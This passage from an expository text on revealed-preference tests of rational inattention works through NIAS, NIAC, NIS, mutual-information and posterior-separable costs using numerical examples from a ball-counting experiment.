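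If instead the payoff of every action in every state is open, the test loses almost all its force. Set

$$u_a(\omega)=2\mu_a(\omega)-\sum_{\omega'}\mu_a(\omega')^2,$$

a formula that forecasters know as the quadratic scoring rule. At the revealed posterior of $a$, any other chosen action $b$ then pays less than $a$ by $\sum_\omega[\mu_a(\omega)-\mu_b(\omega)]^2$, and unchosen actions can have payoffs low enough never to matter. Every table with at least two different revealed posteriors therefore passes with a strict inequality.

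Assumptions about the shape of the payoffs can restore some of this force. Bhatt (2025), in *Uncertainty, Single Crossing Property, and Stochastic Choice Data*, orders states and actions and assumes that if a higher action is better in one state, it is also better in every higher state. Bhatt also assumes that higher signals make higher states relatively more likely. Choices fit both assumptions exactly when the probability of a higher action, relative to a lower one, never falls as the state rises. In the 5-point table, the ratio of $a_2$ to $a_1$ rises from $0.13/0.37=0.35$ at 49 red balls to $0.30/0.20=1.5$ at 51, so the data pass. A failure would be evidence against the two assumptions together, but wouldn't show which one was wrong.

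If the prior is also unknown, the inequalities contain products of unknown probabilities and unknown payoffs. Caplin and Dean note that the conditions are then no longer linear, but that some data can still violate them when the prizes are known.

### What a failure can mean

NIAS must hold under every information cost, so no cost can explain a violation. The case with the tripled reward shows several other possible explanations.

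The observer may be wrong about the payoffs. A participant who valued the larger reward at less than 1.85 times the smaller one would have satisfied NIAS. Paying participants in probability points instead of cash avoids this risk.

The participant may also have started from different odds. Someone who gave 49 red balls a prior probability between about 0.62 and 0.87 would have had good reason to make these choices even with the tripled reward. A single table cannot separate this explanation from the previous one, because multiplying the payoffs in one state by some factor has the same effect on the inequalities as multiplying that state's prior odds by the same factor.

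Another possibility is that the participant did not update by Bayes' rule. Suppose that someone gets evidence that justifies a posterior of 0.649 but forms a posterior of 0.8 instead. With the tripled reward, this person takes $a_1$, which they should do only if the justified posterior is above 0.75, so the data violate NIAS. With equal rewards, the same mistake would not change any choice, so the test would not detect it. Caplin and Martin assume that people know how their perceptions relate to the consequences of their actions. They justify this by saying that people learn the relationship through trial and error, which their model does not include. The assumption is less plausible for someone new to a task.

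Finally, participants sometimes press the wrong button. Suppose a participant's impression from a glance at the screen is right 80% of the time, and she means to follow it. With the tripled reward, slips in more than about 8% of rounds would pull the revealed posterior for $a_1$ below 0.75 and cause a violation, whereas with equal rewards she could slip in almost half the rounds and still pass.

Pooling data from participants who face the same odds and payoffs cannot cause a violation. The inequalities are linear in the joint table, so if each person's table satisfies them, the average does too. However, pooling can hide a violation when some people's good choices outweigh other people's mistakes.

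## Testing several decision problems when the cost is unknown

The observer can always explain a single table that satisfies NIAS by assuming that the agent got the information in the revealed policy for free and could learn nothing else. When the same agent faces a second problem, the observer must also explain why the agent did not use the information from one problem in the other, and sometimes no cost function can explain this.

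Caplin and Dean give an example with two equally likely states. In the first problem, action $a$ pays 10 in state $\omega_1$, action $b$ pays 20 in state $\omega_2$, and each pays nothing in the other state. The agent takes the action that pays with probability 2/3 in each state. In the second problem, $b$ pays only 10, and the agent takes the action that pays with probability 3/4 in each state. Both tables satisfy NIAS. The first satisfies it with equality, because when the agent takes $a$, its revealed posterior for $\omega_1$ is 2/3, and at that belief both actions have an expected payoff of 6.67.

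The agent learns more in the problem where learning matters less. We can see why this is a difficulty by calculating what each revealed policy would earn in each problem if the agent chose the best action at each posterior. The second policy has posteriors of 3/4 and 1/4 for $\omega_1$. In the first problem, an agent with this policy would choose $a$ at 3/4, for an expected payoff of 7.5, and $b$ at 1/4, for an expected payoff of 15, earning 11.25 on average. The other entries follow in the same way.

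| Gross payoff | With the first policy | With the second policy |
|---|---|---|
| First problem | **10** | 11.25 |
| Second problem | 6.67 | **7.5** |

In the first problem, the agent did not choose the second policy, although it would have earned 1.25 more, so the second policy must cost at least 1.25 more than the first. In the second problem, the agent chose the second policy for a gain of only 0.83, so the second policy can cost at most 0.83 more. No cost function meets both requirements. Equivalently, exchanging the two policies would have raised total earnings before costs from $10+7.5=17.5$ to about $11.25+6.67=17.92$ without changing the total cost.

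### Adding the inequalities round a cycle

The general condition comes from the same comparison. Number the decision problems, and let $q_i$ be the revealed policy in problem $i$. Write $G_i(p)$ for the highest gross payoff the agent can get in problem $i$ with policy $p$. Suppose for the moment that the agent used exactly the revealed policies and faced the same cost function $C$ throughout. Choosing $q_i$ over the policy from the next problem on some list of $m$ problems is optimal only if

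$$G_i(q_i)-C(q_i)\;\ge\;G_i(q_{i+1})-C(q_{i+1}).$$

Let the list close into a cycle, so that the last problem is compared with the first and $q_{m+1}=q_1$. When we add the inequalities, each policy's cost appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}G_i(q_i)\;\ge\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}G_i(q_{i+1}).$$

*No Improving Attention Cycles*, or NIAC, requires this inequality for every cycle of decision problems. The observer can calculate both sides from the tables and the payoffs.

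The condition holds even if the agent knew more than the revealed policies show. The agent's true policies satisfy the summed inequality, by the argument just given. In its own problem, each true policy yields the same payoff as the revealed policy, since both lead to the same choices. In any other problem, the true policy yields at least as much, by Blackwell's theorem. Replacing true policies with revealed ones therefore leaves the left side unchanged and cannot raise the right side.

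Sometimes a test must compare more than two problems at once. Suppose three fair coins lie under three cups, and a person looks under one cup before calling heads or tails for two of the coins. Problem 1 pays 8 for calling coin 1 correctly and 12 for coin 2. Problem 2 pays 8 for coin 2 and 12 for coin 3, and problem 3 pays 8 for coin 3 and 12 for coin 1. In each problem, the person looks at the coin worth 8 and guesses the one worth 12, for an expected payoff of $8+6=14$. Looking at the coin worth 12 would have given $12+4=16$, and looking at the coin that pays nothing would have given 10.

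Exchanging policies between any two of these problems lowers the total from 28 to 26, because one problem gains 2 and the other loses 4. Rotating the policies among all three raises the total from 42 to 48. The first problem shows that coin 2 costs at least 2 more to look at than coin 1, the second that coin 3 costs at least 2 more than coin 2, and the third that coin 1 costs at least 2 more than coin 3.

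NIAC assumes that the cost function is the same in every problem. If the person looked under the cups on three different days, and a different cup was hard to reach each day, their choices could be sensible and still fail the test. Tiredness or practice could also change the cost function over a long experiment.

### Finding a cost that fits

Caplin and Dean's main theorem is that NIAS and NIAC are together sufficient as well as necessary. *Given the payoffs and the prior, a finite collection of choice rules is optimal under some common information cost if and only if it satisfies both conditions.*

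For the proof of sufficiency, Caplin and Dean treat the revealed policies as objects to hand out, one to each decision problem, with $G_i(q_j)$ as the value of giving policy $j$ to problem $i$. Any way of reshuffling the policies breaks up into separate cycles. By NIAC no cycle raises the total value, so the observed assignment has the highest total. Tjalling Koopmans and Martin Beckmann showed in 1957 that a best assignment of this kind always has supporting prices, at which no one would rather pay for a different object. These are the shadow prices in the linear program that finds the best assignment. If we take the price of each revealed policy as its information cost, and make all other policies unavailable, then

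$$G_i(q_i)-C(q_i)\;\ge\;G_i(q_j)-C(q_j)\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } j,$$

so every revealed policy is optimal in its own problem. NIAS then ensures that the observed actions are the best ones to take with that policy.

*Rational Inattention Lecture 1* (Dean 2022) constructs the costs directly, up to a constant. It picks one problem as a starting point and sets the cost of its policy to zero. Every other problem is linked to the starting point by chains of problems. The loss at each link is the gross payoff the agent would give up by using the next problem's policy, and the cost is the lowest total loss along any chain. If NIAC failed, a chain could repeat an improving cycle indefinitely, and the total would fall without limit.

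In the ball-counting task, the two correct guesses carry equal rewards, and in every row participants took the action that was likelier to be right. The gross payoff from any row's policy is therefore the reward times that row's accuracy. The total is highest when more accurate policies go with larger rewards, so NIAC holds exactly when accuracy never falls as the reward rises. The printed accuracies rise with the reward (0.67, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.75), so all four tables pass together. Dean gives an example that fails, in which a person is right 3/4 of the time for a reward of 10 and 2/3 of the time for a reward of 20. The choice at 10 implies that the better information costs at most 5/6 more, but the choice at 20 implies that it costs at least 1 and 2/3 more.

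The theorem implies that some cost function explains the ball data. One such function assigns costs of 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 4.5 points to the policies in the four rows. Ignoring the screen has zero cost, and the cost of a mixture is the average of the costs of the policies in it. The table shows the payoff after subtracting these costs, with the best choice for each reward in bold.

| Reward | Ignore the screen | 5-point policy | 40-point policy | 70-point policy | 95-point policy |
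|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.50 | **2.85** | 2.05 | 1.60 | −0.75 |
| 40 | 20.00 | 26.30 | **26.90** | 26.80 | 25.50 |
| 70 | 35.00 | 46.40 | 48.20 | **48.40** | 48.00 |
| 95 | 47.50 | 63.15 | 65.95 | 66.40 | **66.75** |

An agent with these costs would choose as the participants did on average, but only by small margins. At a reward of 40, the agent would lose only 0.10 points by using the 70-point policy.

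### How closely choices pin down the cost

Other costs would explain the ball data as well. Each pair of problems limits the difference between two costs from both sides:

$$G_j(q_i)-G_j(q_j)\;\le\;C(q_i)-C(q_j)\;\le\;G_i(q_i)-G_i(q_j).$$

The upper limit holds because the agent chose $q_i$ in problem $i$, so the extra information cannot have cost more than it added to the expected payoff there. The lower limit holds because the agent did not choose $q_i$ in problem $j$, so the extra information must cost at least as much as it would have added there. In the ball task, the difference in cost is at least the gain in accuracy times the smaller reward and at most that gain times the larger reward.

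| Step between rows | Gain in accuracy | Least extra cost | Greatest extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 40 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 1.60 |
| 40 to 70 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 70 to 95 | 0.03 | 2.10 | 2.85 |

Comparing the 5- and 95-point rows directly puts the difference in their costs between $5\times0.08=0.40$ and $95\times0.08=7.60$. Going through the two rows in between and adding up the limits in the table narrows the range to 2.70–5.15. Caplin and Dean show that the tightest limits come from searching over all such chains of rows. These figures are rough, because a gain of 0.01 is no larger than the rounding in the published tables.

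If ignoring the screen is free, the observer can also bound the cost of each policy. The 5-point policy costs between 0 and 0.85 points, as found earlier, so the 95-point policy costs between 2.70 and 6.00 points.

More closely spaced rewards would narrow the range further. If an experimenter raised the reward one point at a time and accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.71 between 20 and 21 points, the extra cost of the more accurate policy would have to lie between 0.80 and 0.84. If the agent chooses from a finite set of policies, a rich enough set of problems can make the range as narrow as the observer likes.

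Choices reveal much less about policies that the agent never uses. At 95 points, counting every ball would have raised the gross payoff from 71.25 to 95, so counting must cost at least 23.75 more than the policy participants used. The data set no upper limit, and counting could as well be impossible. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) turn this reasoning into an explicit cost for every policy $p$:

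$$C(p)=\max_i\,\{C(q_i)+G_i(p)-G_i(q_i)\}.$$

This is the lowest cost at which the agent would have no reason to switch to $p$ in any of the observed problems. With the four costs chosen above, full counting has a cost of 28.25 points. The formula gives a monotone and convex cost, and subtracting a constant gives inattention a cost of zero.

### Assumptions that add nothing, and one that does

Caplin and Dean's result on cost functions, described earlier, implies that assuming a monotone, convex cost with free inattention never leads to rejecting data that satisfy NIAS and NIAC. Monotonicity holds automatically among the policies the agent uses. Suppose the revealed policy in problem $i$ is more informative than the one in problem $j$. By Blackwell's theorem, it would have given at least as high a gross payoff in problem $j$, yet the agent did not choose it there, so it can't cost less. Convexity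 adds no restriction because if a mixture of policies has the average of their costs, its net payoff is the average of their net payoffs, which can't exceed the highest of them.

Learning in stages adds no restriction either. In Caplin and Dean's sequential model, an agent decides after each period whether to stop and, if not, what to look at next given what it has already found. The cost of each step may depend on earlier ones, so the agent can grow tired. The observer sees only the final choice, not how long it took. Each learning plan produces a distribution of final posteriors and has an expected total cost. Choosing the best plan is therefore equivalent to choosing a distribution of final posteriors, with each distribution costing as much as the plan that produces it at the lowest expected cost. NIAS and NIAC thus remain the right conditions.

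However, an observer who assumes that more information always costs *strictly* more will reject some data that pass both tests. In the first problem of the opening example, the agent earned 10 before costs. An agent who learned nothing and always took $b$ would also have earned $0.5\times20=10$. The information did not raise earnings, so the agent would not have acquired it at any positive cost. The first table alone therefore contradicts strict monotonicity, although it satisfies NIAS and NIAC cannot reject a single problem.

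Caplin and Dean's counterexample works the same way. Two actions each pay 10, in opposite states, a third pays a sure 7.5, and an agent who is right 3/4 of the time never takes the third. In both examples, the contradiction depends on an exact tie. If $b$ had paid 19.9 instead of 20 in the first problem, the information would have been worth about 0.017, and a strictly positive cost below that amount would have explained the choices. With frequencies estimated from a few hundred rounds, an observer could hardly tell the two cases apart.

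### When each policy is either free or unavailable

The cost function in the ball example gives participants a reason to accept lower accuracy at 5 points, since better information costs more than it would earn. An agent with a fixed capacity has no such reason, because any policy it used in one problem was also free in every other. The costs therefore drop out of each comparison separately. Caplin and colleagues call the resulting condition *No Improving Switches*, or NIS:

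$$\sum_{a,\omega}P_i(a,\omega)\,u^i_a(\omega)\;\ge\;G_i(q_j)\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } j,$$

where $P_i$ is the joint table and $u^i_a$ the payoff of action $a$ in problem $i$. The left side is the gross payoff the agent actually earned. When $j=i$, the condition is NIAS. Adding the inequalities round a cycle gives NIAC. Caplin and colleagues prove that NIS is necessary and sufficient for choices to come from a fixed set of available policies. For sufficiency, the observer can simply take the revealed policies as the available set.

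The first two rows of the ball data show that NIS is stricter than NIAS and NIAC together.

| Gross payoff | With the 5-point policy | With the 40-point policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of 5 | **3.35** | 3.55 |
| Reward of 40 | 26.80 | **28.40** |

Exchanging the policies would gain 0.20 at the small reward and lose 1.60 at the large one, so NIAC holds. (Caplin and colleagues report a gain of 0.21, from unrounded data.) The gain at the small reward is enough to violate NIS, because if participants could have had the 40-point information for free, they should have used it at 5 points too. The cost limits in the previous part lead to the same result, since the 40-point policy must cost at least 0.20 more than the 5-point policy, whereas a fixed capacity requires them to cost the same.

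NIS requires identical accuracy at every reward in the ball task, but in other tasks it can allow a person's information to vary with the rewards. Suppose two cups each hide a coin, and a person can look under only one cup before naming both coins. Naming coin 1 correctly pays 12 and naming coin 2 correctly pays 8, and the rewards are then reversed. A person who always looks at the coin worth 12 earns 16 on average in each case, but would earn only 14 after the reversal by looking under the same cup as before. These choices satisfy NIS, even though the person looks at a different coin when the rewards change.

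### An example that fails for every prior and every useful payoff function

Caplin and Dean extend the theorem to an observer who doesn't know the payoffs or the prior, only which prize each action brings in each state. The data fit the model if some prior and some values for the prizes satisfy both NIAS and NIAC, with at least one NIAS inequality strict, which again rules out valuing all prizes equally.

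They also show that NIAC can reject data that NIAS alone would accept. In the ball task, suppose a correct guess brings prize $x$, a wrong guess brings prize $y$, and a third button brings $x$ whatever the state. When all three buttons are available, a participant always takes $a_1$ at 49 red balls and $a_2$ at 51. When the third button is missing, the participant always takes $a_1$.

With three buttons, the participant knows the state and picks the action that gives $x$ when another would have given $y$. So $x$ must be worth at least as much as $y$, and strictly more if the prizes are not all equal in value. With two buttons, always taking $a_1$ satisfies NIAS as long as 49 red balls are at least as likely as 51. Both tables can therefore satisfy NIAS.

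Now exchange the policies. With full information and two buttons, the participant would always get $x$. With no information and three buttons, the participant would also always get $x$, by pressing the third. The total gross payoff rises by

$$\mu_0(\omega_2)\,[u(x)-u(y)],$$

which is positive for every prior that gives 51 red balls some probability. NIAC fails, because the participant gathered full information when a sure button made it worthless and then gathered none when it was useful. If full information was cheap enough for the first case, it was cheap enough for the second.

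This example depends on knowing that the third button brings the same prize as a correct guess. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that arbitrary choices of payoffs and cost can satisfy NIAS and NIAC when the observer knows neither. For example, if the observer may choose the quadratic payoffs from the previous section separately for each problem, every table is optimal under a single cost, the expected value of $\sum_\omega\mu(\omega)^2$ minus its value at the prior. At any posterior $\mu$, the payoff of action $a$ is then $\sum_\omega\mu(\omega)^2$ minus the squared distance from $\mu$ to the revealed posterior $\mu_a$. No policy can do better than the revealed one, because that distance is always zero under it.

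### Costs that are not subtracted from payoffs

NIAC also depends on the agent subtracting the cost of information from the gross payoff. Dean warns that this assumption restricts behaviour and cites *Costly information acquisition* (Chambers, Liu and Rehbeck, 2020), which characterizes choices when costs are multiplicative, act as a constraint, or combine with payoffs in other ways. Its results cover the case in which learning takes time and the observer does not know how much.

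Suppose that learning delays the payoff, and that the delay multiplies its value by a factor $\delta(p)$ between 0 and 1. Choosing $q_i$ is then optimal only if $\delta(q_i)\,G_i(q_i)\ge\delta(q_{i+1})\,G_i(q_{i+1})$. If all gross payoffs are positive, we can multiply these inequalities round a cycle, and the delay factors cancel as the costs did before:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{m}G_i(q_i)\;\ge\;\prod_{i=1}^{m}G_i(q_{i+1}).$$

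This is NIAC with the logarithm of each gross payoff in place of the payoff itself. In the opening example, the observed product is $10\times7.5=75$ and the exchanged product is $11.25\times6.67=75$. Because the products are equal, the choices just pass this test, even though no subtracted cost could explain them. If the second policy causes a delay that reduces payoffs to 8/9 of their value and the first causes no delay, the agent is indifferent between them in both problems. The delay removes 1.25 points in the first problem and 0.83 in the second, because the second policy's gross payoff is larger in the first.

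With such costs, the level of the payoffs matters. Suppose the agent also gets 10 points for taking part, paid at the same time as the rest. This doesn't affect NIAC, since it adds 20 to both totals. In the product test, the observed side becomes $20\times17.5=350$ and the exchanged side becomes $21.25\times16.67=354.2$, so the data now fail the test.

A pure delay also explains the ball data poorly. With a pure delay, raising the reward from 5 to 95 points multiplies the payoff from every policy by 19 and leaves the policies' ranking unchanged. Participants could then have become more accurate only if they were indifferent among all four policies at every reward.

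Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy consider another departure, in which the agent multiplies the gross payoff in each problem by a positive weight specific to that problem before subtracting the cost. They show that the resulting test, a weighted version of NIAC, is the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) applied to information policies, and that ordinary NIAC is the stricter case in which all the weights equal 1. GARP, a standard test of consumer choice, rules out revealed-preference cycles with a strict step. Afriat's theorem states that a consumer's purchases satisfy GARP exactly when they are consistent with maximizing a continuous and increasing utility function (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*).

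The opening example passes the weighted test too. If the agent counts each point in the second problem twice, the second policy's advantage there is 1.67 instead of 0.83, and an extra cost of 1.5 fits both choices. In the ball task, the weighted test can't rule anything out. Even a person whose accuracy fell as the reward rose would pass, because the observer could give the larger rewards smaller weights.

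The three-coin example still fails. Whatever the weights, the first problem shows that coin 2 costs more to look at than coin 1, the second that coin 3 costs more than coin 2, and the third that coin 1 costs more than coin 3. According to Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, Chambers and colleagues test their more general model with NIAS and a Generalized Axiom of Costly Information. In this model, an agent can combine payoffs and information in any way, as long as a higher gross payoff is better when the information is the same. Even this agent could not make the three-button choices. Getting $x$ for certain after counting would have to be at least as good as getting $x$ for certain without counting, which is better than getting $x$ only some of the time without counting. Yet with two buttons, the participant chose to get $x$ only some of the time without counting when they could have counted and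 got $x$ for certain.

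## Testing for a particular cost when the payoffs are known

NIAS and NIAC together test whether any information cost fits the data. Applied work usually assumes a particular cost, most often mutual information, and this assumption can rule out far more datasets. Dean and Neligh call the mutual information model extremely restrictive because its only free parameter is the price of information.

### Mutual information

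With Shannon entropy in natural logarithms, $H(\mu)=-\sum_\omega\mu(\omega)\ln\mu(\omega)$, the mutual information cost used earlier is

$$C(p)=\theta\Big[H(\mu_0)-\sum_\mu p(\mu)H(\mu)\Big],$$

so $\theta$ is the price of removing one unit of entropy, and one bit is 0.693 units.

Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay found the choice rule that is optimal under this cost:

$$s_a(\omega)=\frac{p_a\,e^{u_a(\omega)/\theta}}{\sum_b p_b\,e^{u_b(\omega)/\theta}}.$$

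This is the logit formula of discrete-choice models, except that it weights each action by $p_a$, its overall probability. Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2025), in *Modeling information acquisition via f-divergence and duality*, present the solution as two steps. The first finds the overall probabilities that maximize $\theta\sum_\omega\mu_0(\omega)\ln\sum_a p_a e^{u_a(\omega)/\theta}$, and the second puts them into the formula.

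An observer can test the formula on the revealed posteriors. Multiplying $s_a(\omega)$ by $\mu_0(\omega)/p_a$ gives $\mu_a(\omega)$, which equals $e^{u_a(\omega)/\theta}$ times a term that is the same for every action. For any two chosen actions $a$ and $b$, therefore,

$$\frac{\mu_a(\omega)}{e^{u_a(\omega)/\theta}}=\frac{\mu_b(\omega)}{e^{u_b(\omega)/\theta}}\quad\text{for every }\omega.$$

This *likelihood-ratio condition* covers only the actions the agent takes. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, pair it with an inequality for every action $d$ that the agent never takes, where $a$ is any chosen action:

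$$\sum_\omega\mu_a(\omega)\,e^{[u_d(\omega)-u_a(\omega)]/\theta}\le 1.$$

Behaviour is optimal under mutual information with factor $\theta$ exactly when both conditions hold.

The inequality is stricter than NIAS. Suppose a participant in the ball task earns 5 points for a correct guess, is right 67% of the time in each state, and has a $\theta$ of 7.06, the value that fits this accuracy. A third button pays 8 points if 49 balls are red and loses 10 if 51 are. At a posterior of 0.67 it is worth 2.06 points, less than the 3.35 from $a_1$, so a participant who never presses it satisfies NIAS. But the sum in the inequality is

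$$0.67\,e^{3/7.06}+0.33\,e^{-10/7.06}=1.10,$$

which is too high. The third button is better than $a_1$ at posteriors above 0.77, and at this price of information the participant should sometimes have learned enough to be that confident.

### One price of information for four rewards

If a participant in the ball task is right with probability $q$ in both states, the likelihood-ratio condition becomes $q/(1-q)=e^{r/\theta}$, or

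$$\theta=\frac{r}{\ln\big(q/(1-q)\big)}.$$

The table applies this formula to the pooled accuracy at each reward. The last two columns show what accuracy would have been at each reward if $\theta$ had stayed at its lowest or highest value.

| Reward | Observed accuracy | Implied $\theta$ | Accuracy if $\theta=7.06$ | Accuracy if $\theta=86.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 7.1 | 67% | 51% |
| 40 | 71% | 44.7 | 99.7% | 61% |
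| 70 | 72% | 74.1 | over 99.9% | 69% |
| 95 | 75% | 86.5 | over 99.9% | 75% |

No single $\theta$ comes close to fitting all four averages, although the cost function from the previous section fits them exactly. A person who chooses to reach 67% accuracy when the reward is 5 points should be almost perfectly accurate when it is 40 points.

These values of $\theta$ are rough calculations from the rounded, pooled tables, not estimates by Dean and Neligh. The lecture slides *Bounded Rationality* give the frequency of wrong choices of $a_1$ at the highest reward as 0.27 rather than the tables' 0.28, which alone lowers the last $\theta$ to about 84. Such differences are very small compared with the twelvefold rise.

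Pooling participants is a more serious concern. Suppose 34% of participants have a $\theta$ of 1 and the rest have a $\theta$ of 190. The first group is right at least 99% of the time at every reward, while the second group's accuracy rises from 51% to 62%. Average accuracy is then 67%, 70%, 73% and 75%, within one percentage point of the data in every row, even though each person fits the model perfectly. The averages reject a common $\theta$, but they don't show that any individual violates the model. Dean and Neligh, who had data on each participant's choices, also conclude that their results are inconsistent with this cost.

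The tables also show that participants chose $a_1$ in 53% to 57% of rounds. Differences in $\theta$ cannot explain this, because with even odds and equal rewards the optimal overall probability of each action is one half at any $\theta$. It could happen if people started out thinking 49 red balls slightly more likely.

### Predictions that hold at every θ

Under a mutual information cost, the choice probabilities in a state depend on that state only through its payoffs. Suppose the screen can show any number of red balls from 40 to 60, and the participant must say whether the number is above or below 50. The model predicts the same accuracy at 40 red balls as at 49, with a jump in choice probabilities at 50. A participant who is more accurate at 40 than at 49 violates the model.

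Caplin, Dean and Leahy base their characterization of mutual information on a stronger version of this property, which they call *Invariance under Compression*. If each action has the same payoff in two states, merging those states into one with their combined probability must leave behaviour unchanged. Suppose a participant faces 47, 49, 51 or 53 red balls with equal probability, and payoffs are the same for 47 and 49 and the same for 51 and 53. The participant must then choose as if 49 and 51 were the only possibilities, each with probability one half.

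The model also restricts what happens when the prior changes. At a reward of 40 and a $\theta$ of 44.7, the participant's posteriors are 0.71 and 0.29. If the experimenter makes 49 red balls 60% likely, the posteriors must stay the same and only their frequencies change, so the participant takes $a_1$ with probability $(0.6-0.29)/0.42=0.74$. Caplin, Dean and Leahy call this property *Locally Invariant Posteriors*. They point out that the drift-diffusion model in psychology shares it, because there a person gathers evidence until beliefs reach a fixed threshold. At a prior of 0.8, which is outside the range of the two posteriors, the participant should learn nothing and always take $a_1$.

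### Why chosen posteriors lie on one plane

Mutual information belongs to a larger class of *posterior-separable* costs, which have the form

$$C(p)=\sum_\mu p(\mu)\,c(\mu)$$

for some convex function $c$ with $c(\mu_0)=0$. Each posterior has its own cost, whatever other posteriors the policy might have led to. For mutual information, $c(\mu)=\theta[H(\mu_0)-H(\mu)]$.

Because the cost splits up in this way, one can subtract it from the payoff at each posterior. The net payoff of action $a$ at posterior $\mu$ is

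$$N_a(\mu)=\sum_\omega\mu(\omega)u_a(\omega)-c(\mu),$$

and the agent's total payoff is the average of these net payoffs. For $a_1$ at a reward of 5, with mutual information and $\theta=7.06$, the figures are:

| Posterior of 49 red | Gross payoff of $a_1$ | $c(\mu)$ | Net payoff of $a_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.65 | 0.42 | 1.23 |
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 0 | 2.50 |
| 0.67 | 3.35 | 0.42 | 2.93 |
| 0.80 | 4.00 | 1.36 | 2.64 |
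| 1.00 | 5.00 | 4.89 | 0.11 |

On a graph with the posterior on the horizontal axis, the gross payoff is a straight line and the net payoff is a hump that peaks at 0.67. The hump for $a_2$ is its mirror image, peaking at 0.33. The net payoff from a policy with two posteriors is the height, at the prior, of the line joining the corresponding points on the humps. The best policy uses the line that is highest at the prior. Here that line is horizontal, at a height of 2.93, and touches both humps at their peaks. With unequal rewards, it would generally slope.

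With more than two states, the line becomes a plane. Suppose a plane $L$ touches the chosen action's net payoff at every chosen posterior, and no action's net payoff is above $L$ anywhere. Any policy then earns at most the average of $L$ over its posteriors. That average is $L(\mu_0)$, because $L$ is linear and the posteriors average to the prior $\mu_0$. The chosen policy earns exactly $L(\mu_0)$, so it is optimal. Conversely, Caplin, Dean and Leahy show that every optimal policy has such a plane.

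If the observer knows $c$ and it is smooth, the plane gives a direct test. The observer finds the plane tangent to one chosen action's net payoff at its revealed posterior, checks that it also touches the others at theirs, and checks that no action rises above it. For mutual information, the plane tangent to action $a$ is

$$L_a(\mu)=\sum_\omega\mu(\omega)\,[u_a(\omega)-\theta\ln\mu_a(\omega)]-\theta H(\mu_0).$$

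Two chosen actions share a plane exactly when the terms in square brackets are equal in every state, which is the likelihood-ratio condition in logarithms. The greatest height of an unchosen action $d$ above the plane is $\theta$ times the logarithm of the sum in the earlier inequality, so $d$ never rises above the plane if that sum is at most 1.

The picture also shows why mutual information fails on the ball data. When accuracy is the same in both states, the agent chooses the accuracy $q$ at which the slope of $c$ equals the reward. To fit the four rows, the slope has to rise from 5 at $q=0.67$ to 95 at $q=0.75$. Under mutual information the slope is $\theta\ln(q/(1-q))$, which grows by only 55% over that range. A convex function whose slope rises much faster there would fit.

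### Testing for posterior separability when c is unknown

An observer who doesn't know $c$ can still test whether any posterior-separable cost fits by using the *No Improving Posterior Cycles* condition from Denti (2022), *Posterior Separable Cost of Information*. This condition exchanges individual posteriors, while NIAC exchanges whole information policies.

Let $g_i(\mu)$ be the highest gross payoff available in problem $i$ at posterior $\mu$. The observer puts any non-negative weights $x_i(\mu)$ on the posteriors revealed in each problem and then reassigns them, giving new weights $y_i(\mu)$. The reassignment must use each posterior as much in total as before, and must leave the weighted sum of posteriors within each problem unchanged. The condition is that no such reassignment raises the total gross payoff:

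$$\sum_i\sum_\mu x_i(\mu)\,g_i(\mu)\;\ge\;\sum_i\sum_\mu y_i(\mu)\,g_i(\mu).$$

This condition follows from the supporting planes. Before the reassignment, every posterior lies on its own problem's plane, and afterwards each lies on or below the plane of its new problem. The sums within each problem are unchanged, so the planes give the same total before and after. The total net payoff therefore cannot have risen. The total cost is the same, because the agent uses the same posteriors equally often, so the total gross payoff cannot have risen either. Denti proves that a finite set of choice rules satisfies NIAS and this condition exactly when some posterior-separable cost explains it.

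For example, suppose a participant is right 70% of the time in each state when the reward is 5. When the reward is 40, the participant takes $a_1$ on half of the screens with 49 red balls and on none with 51. Accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, so the data satisfy NIAS and NIAC. The revealed posteriors are 0.7 and 0.3 at the small reward, and 1 and 1/3 at the large one.

The violation comes from the posterior of 1/3, which is the average of 0.3, with weight 11/12, and 0.7, with weight 1/12. The better guess is right two-thirds of the time at 1/3 and 70% of the time at 0.3 or 0.7. Swapping the 1/3 at the large reward for the 0.3 and 0.7 at the small reward therefore gains 1.33 points per unit of weight at the large reward and loses only 0.17 at the small one. Some information cost explains these choices, but it cannot be posterior-separable.

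When only the reward changes in the ball task, the same argument implies that no posterior revealed at a higher reward can lie strictly between the two revealed at a lower reward. The pooled posteriors pass this test because they move farther apart each time the reward rises. Some posterior-separable cost fits all four rows, so these data are inconsistent with mutual information but not with the whole posterior-separable class.

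Denti shows that checking the condition for any finite data set requires solving only one linear program. The program also measures how badly the data fail. The observer limits how much of each posterior can move to another problem, then relaxes the limits as far as possible without finding an improvement. Data that fail only when the limits are almost fully relaxed are close to passing.

Caplin, Dean and Leahy's characterization requires much richer data, with choices observed from every possible menu at every prior. Besides NIAS and NIAC, its main axiom is *Separability*. Suppose a participant takes $a_2$ at a posterior of 0.29, and the experimenter wants the other posterior to be 0.8 instead of 0.71. The axiom requires that some replacement for $a_1$ would achieve this while the participant still took $a_2$ at 0.29. No finite experiment can refute the claim that such an action exists,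 so Denti's condition is the more practical test. However, the richer data let the observer recover the cost itself. At a reward of 5 and a $\theta$ of 7.06, the participant's net payoff is 2.93. If the experimenter adds a button with a sure payment and gradually raises the payment, the participant stops looking at the screen once the payment reaches 2.93 points. The cost of the information is then $3.35-2.93=0.42$.

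### When the prior also changes

Posterior separability alone does not restrict how $c$ changes with the prior. A *uniformly* posterior-separable cost uses the same function for every prior, apart from a constant that sets the cost of learning nothing to zero. Caplin, Dean and Leahy show that adding Locally Invariant Posteriors to the earlier axioms leads to this narrower class, and that mutual information is the only cost in the class that satisfies Invariance under Compression.

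Denti extends the finite test by letting the observer reassign posteriors across priors as well as menus. Under the extended test, a participant who counts every ball at one reward must also count every ball at a slightly higher reward, even if they are almost certain beforehand that there are 49 red balls. Denti calls this counterintuitive, since someone nearly sure of the answer might reasonably not look at all.

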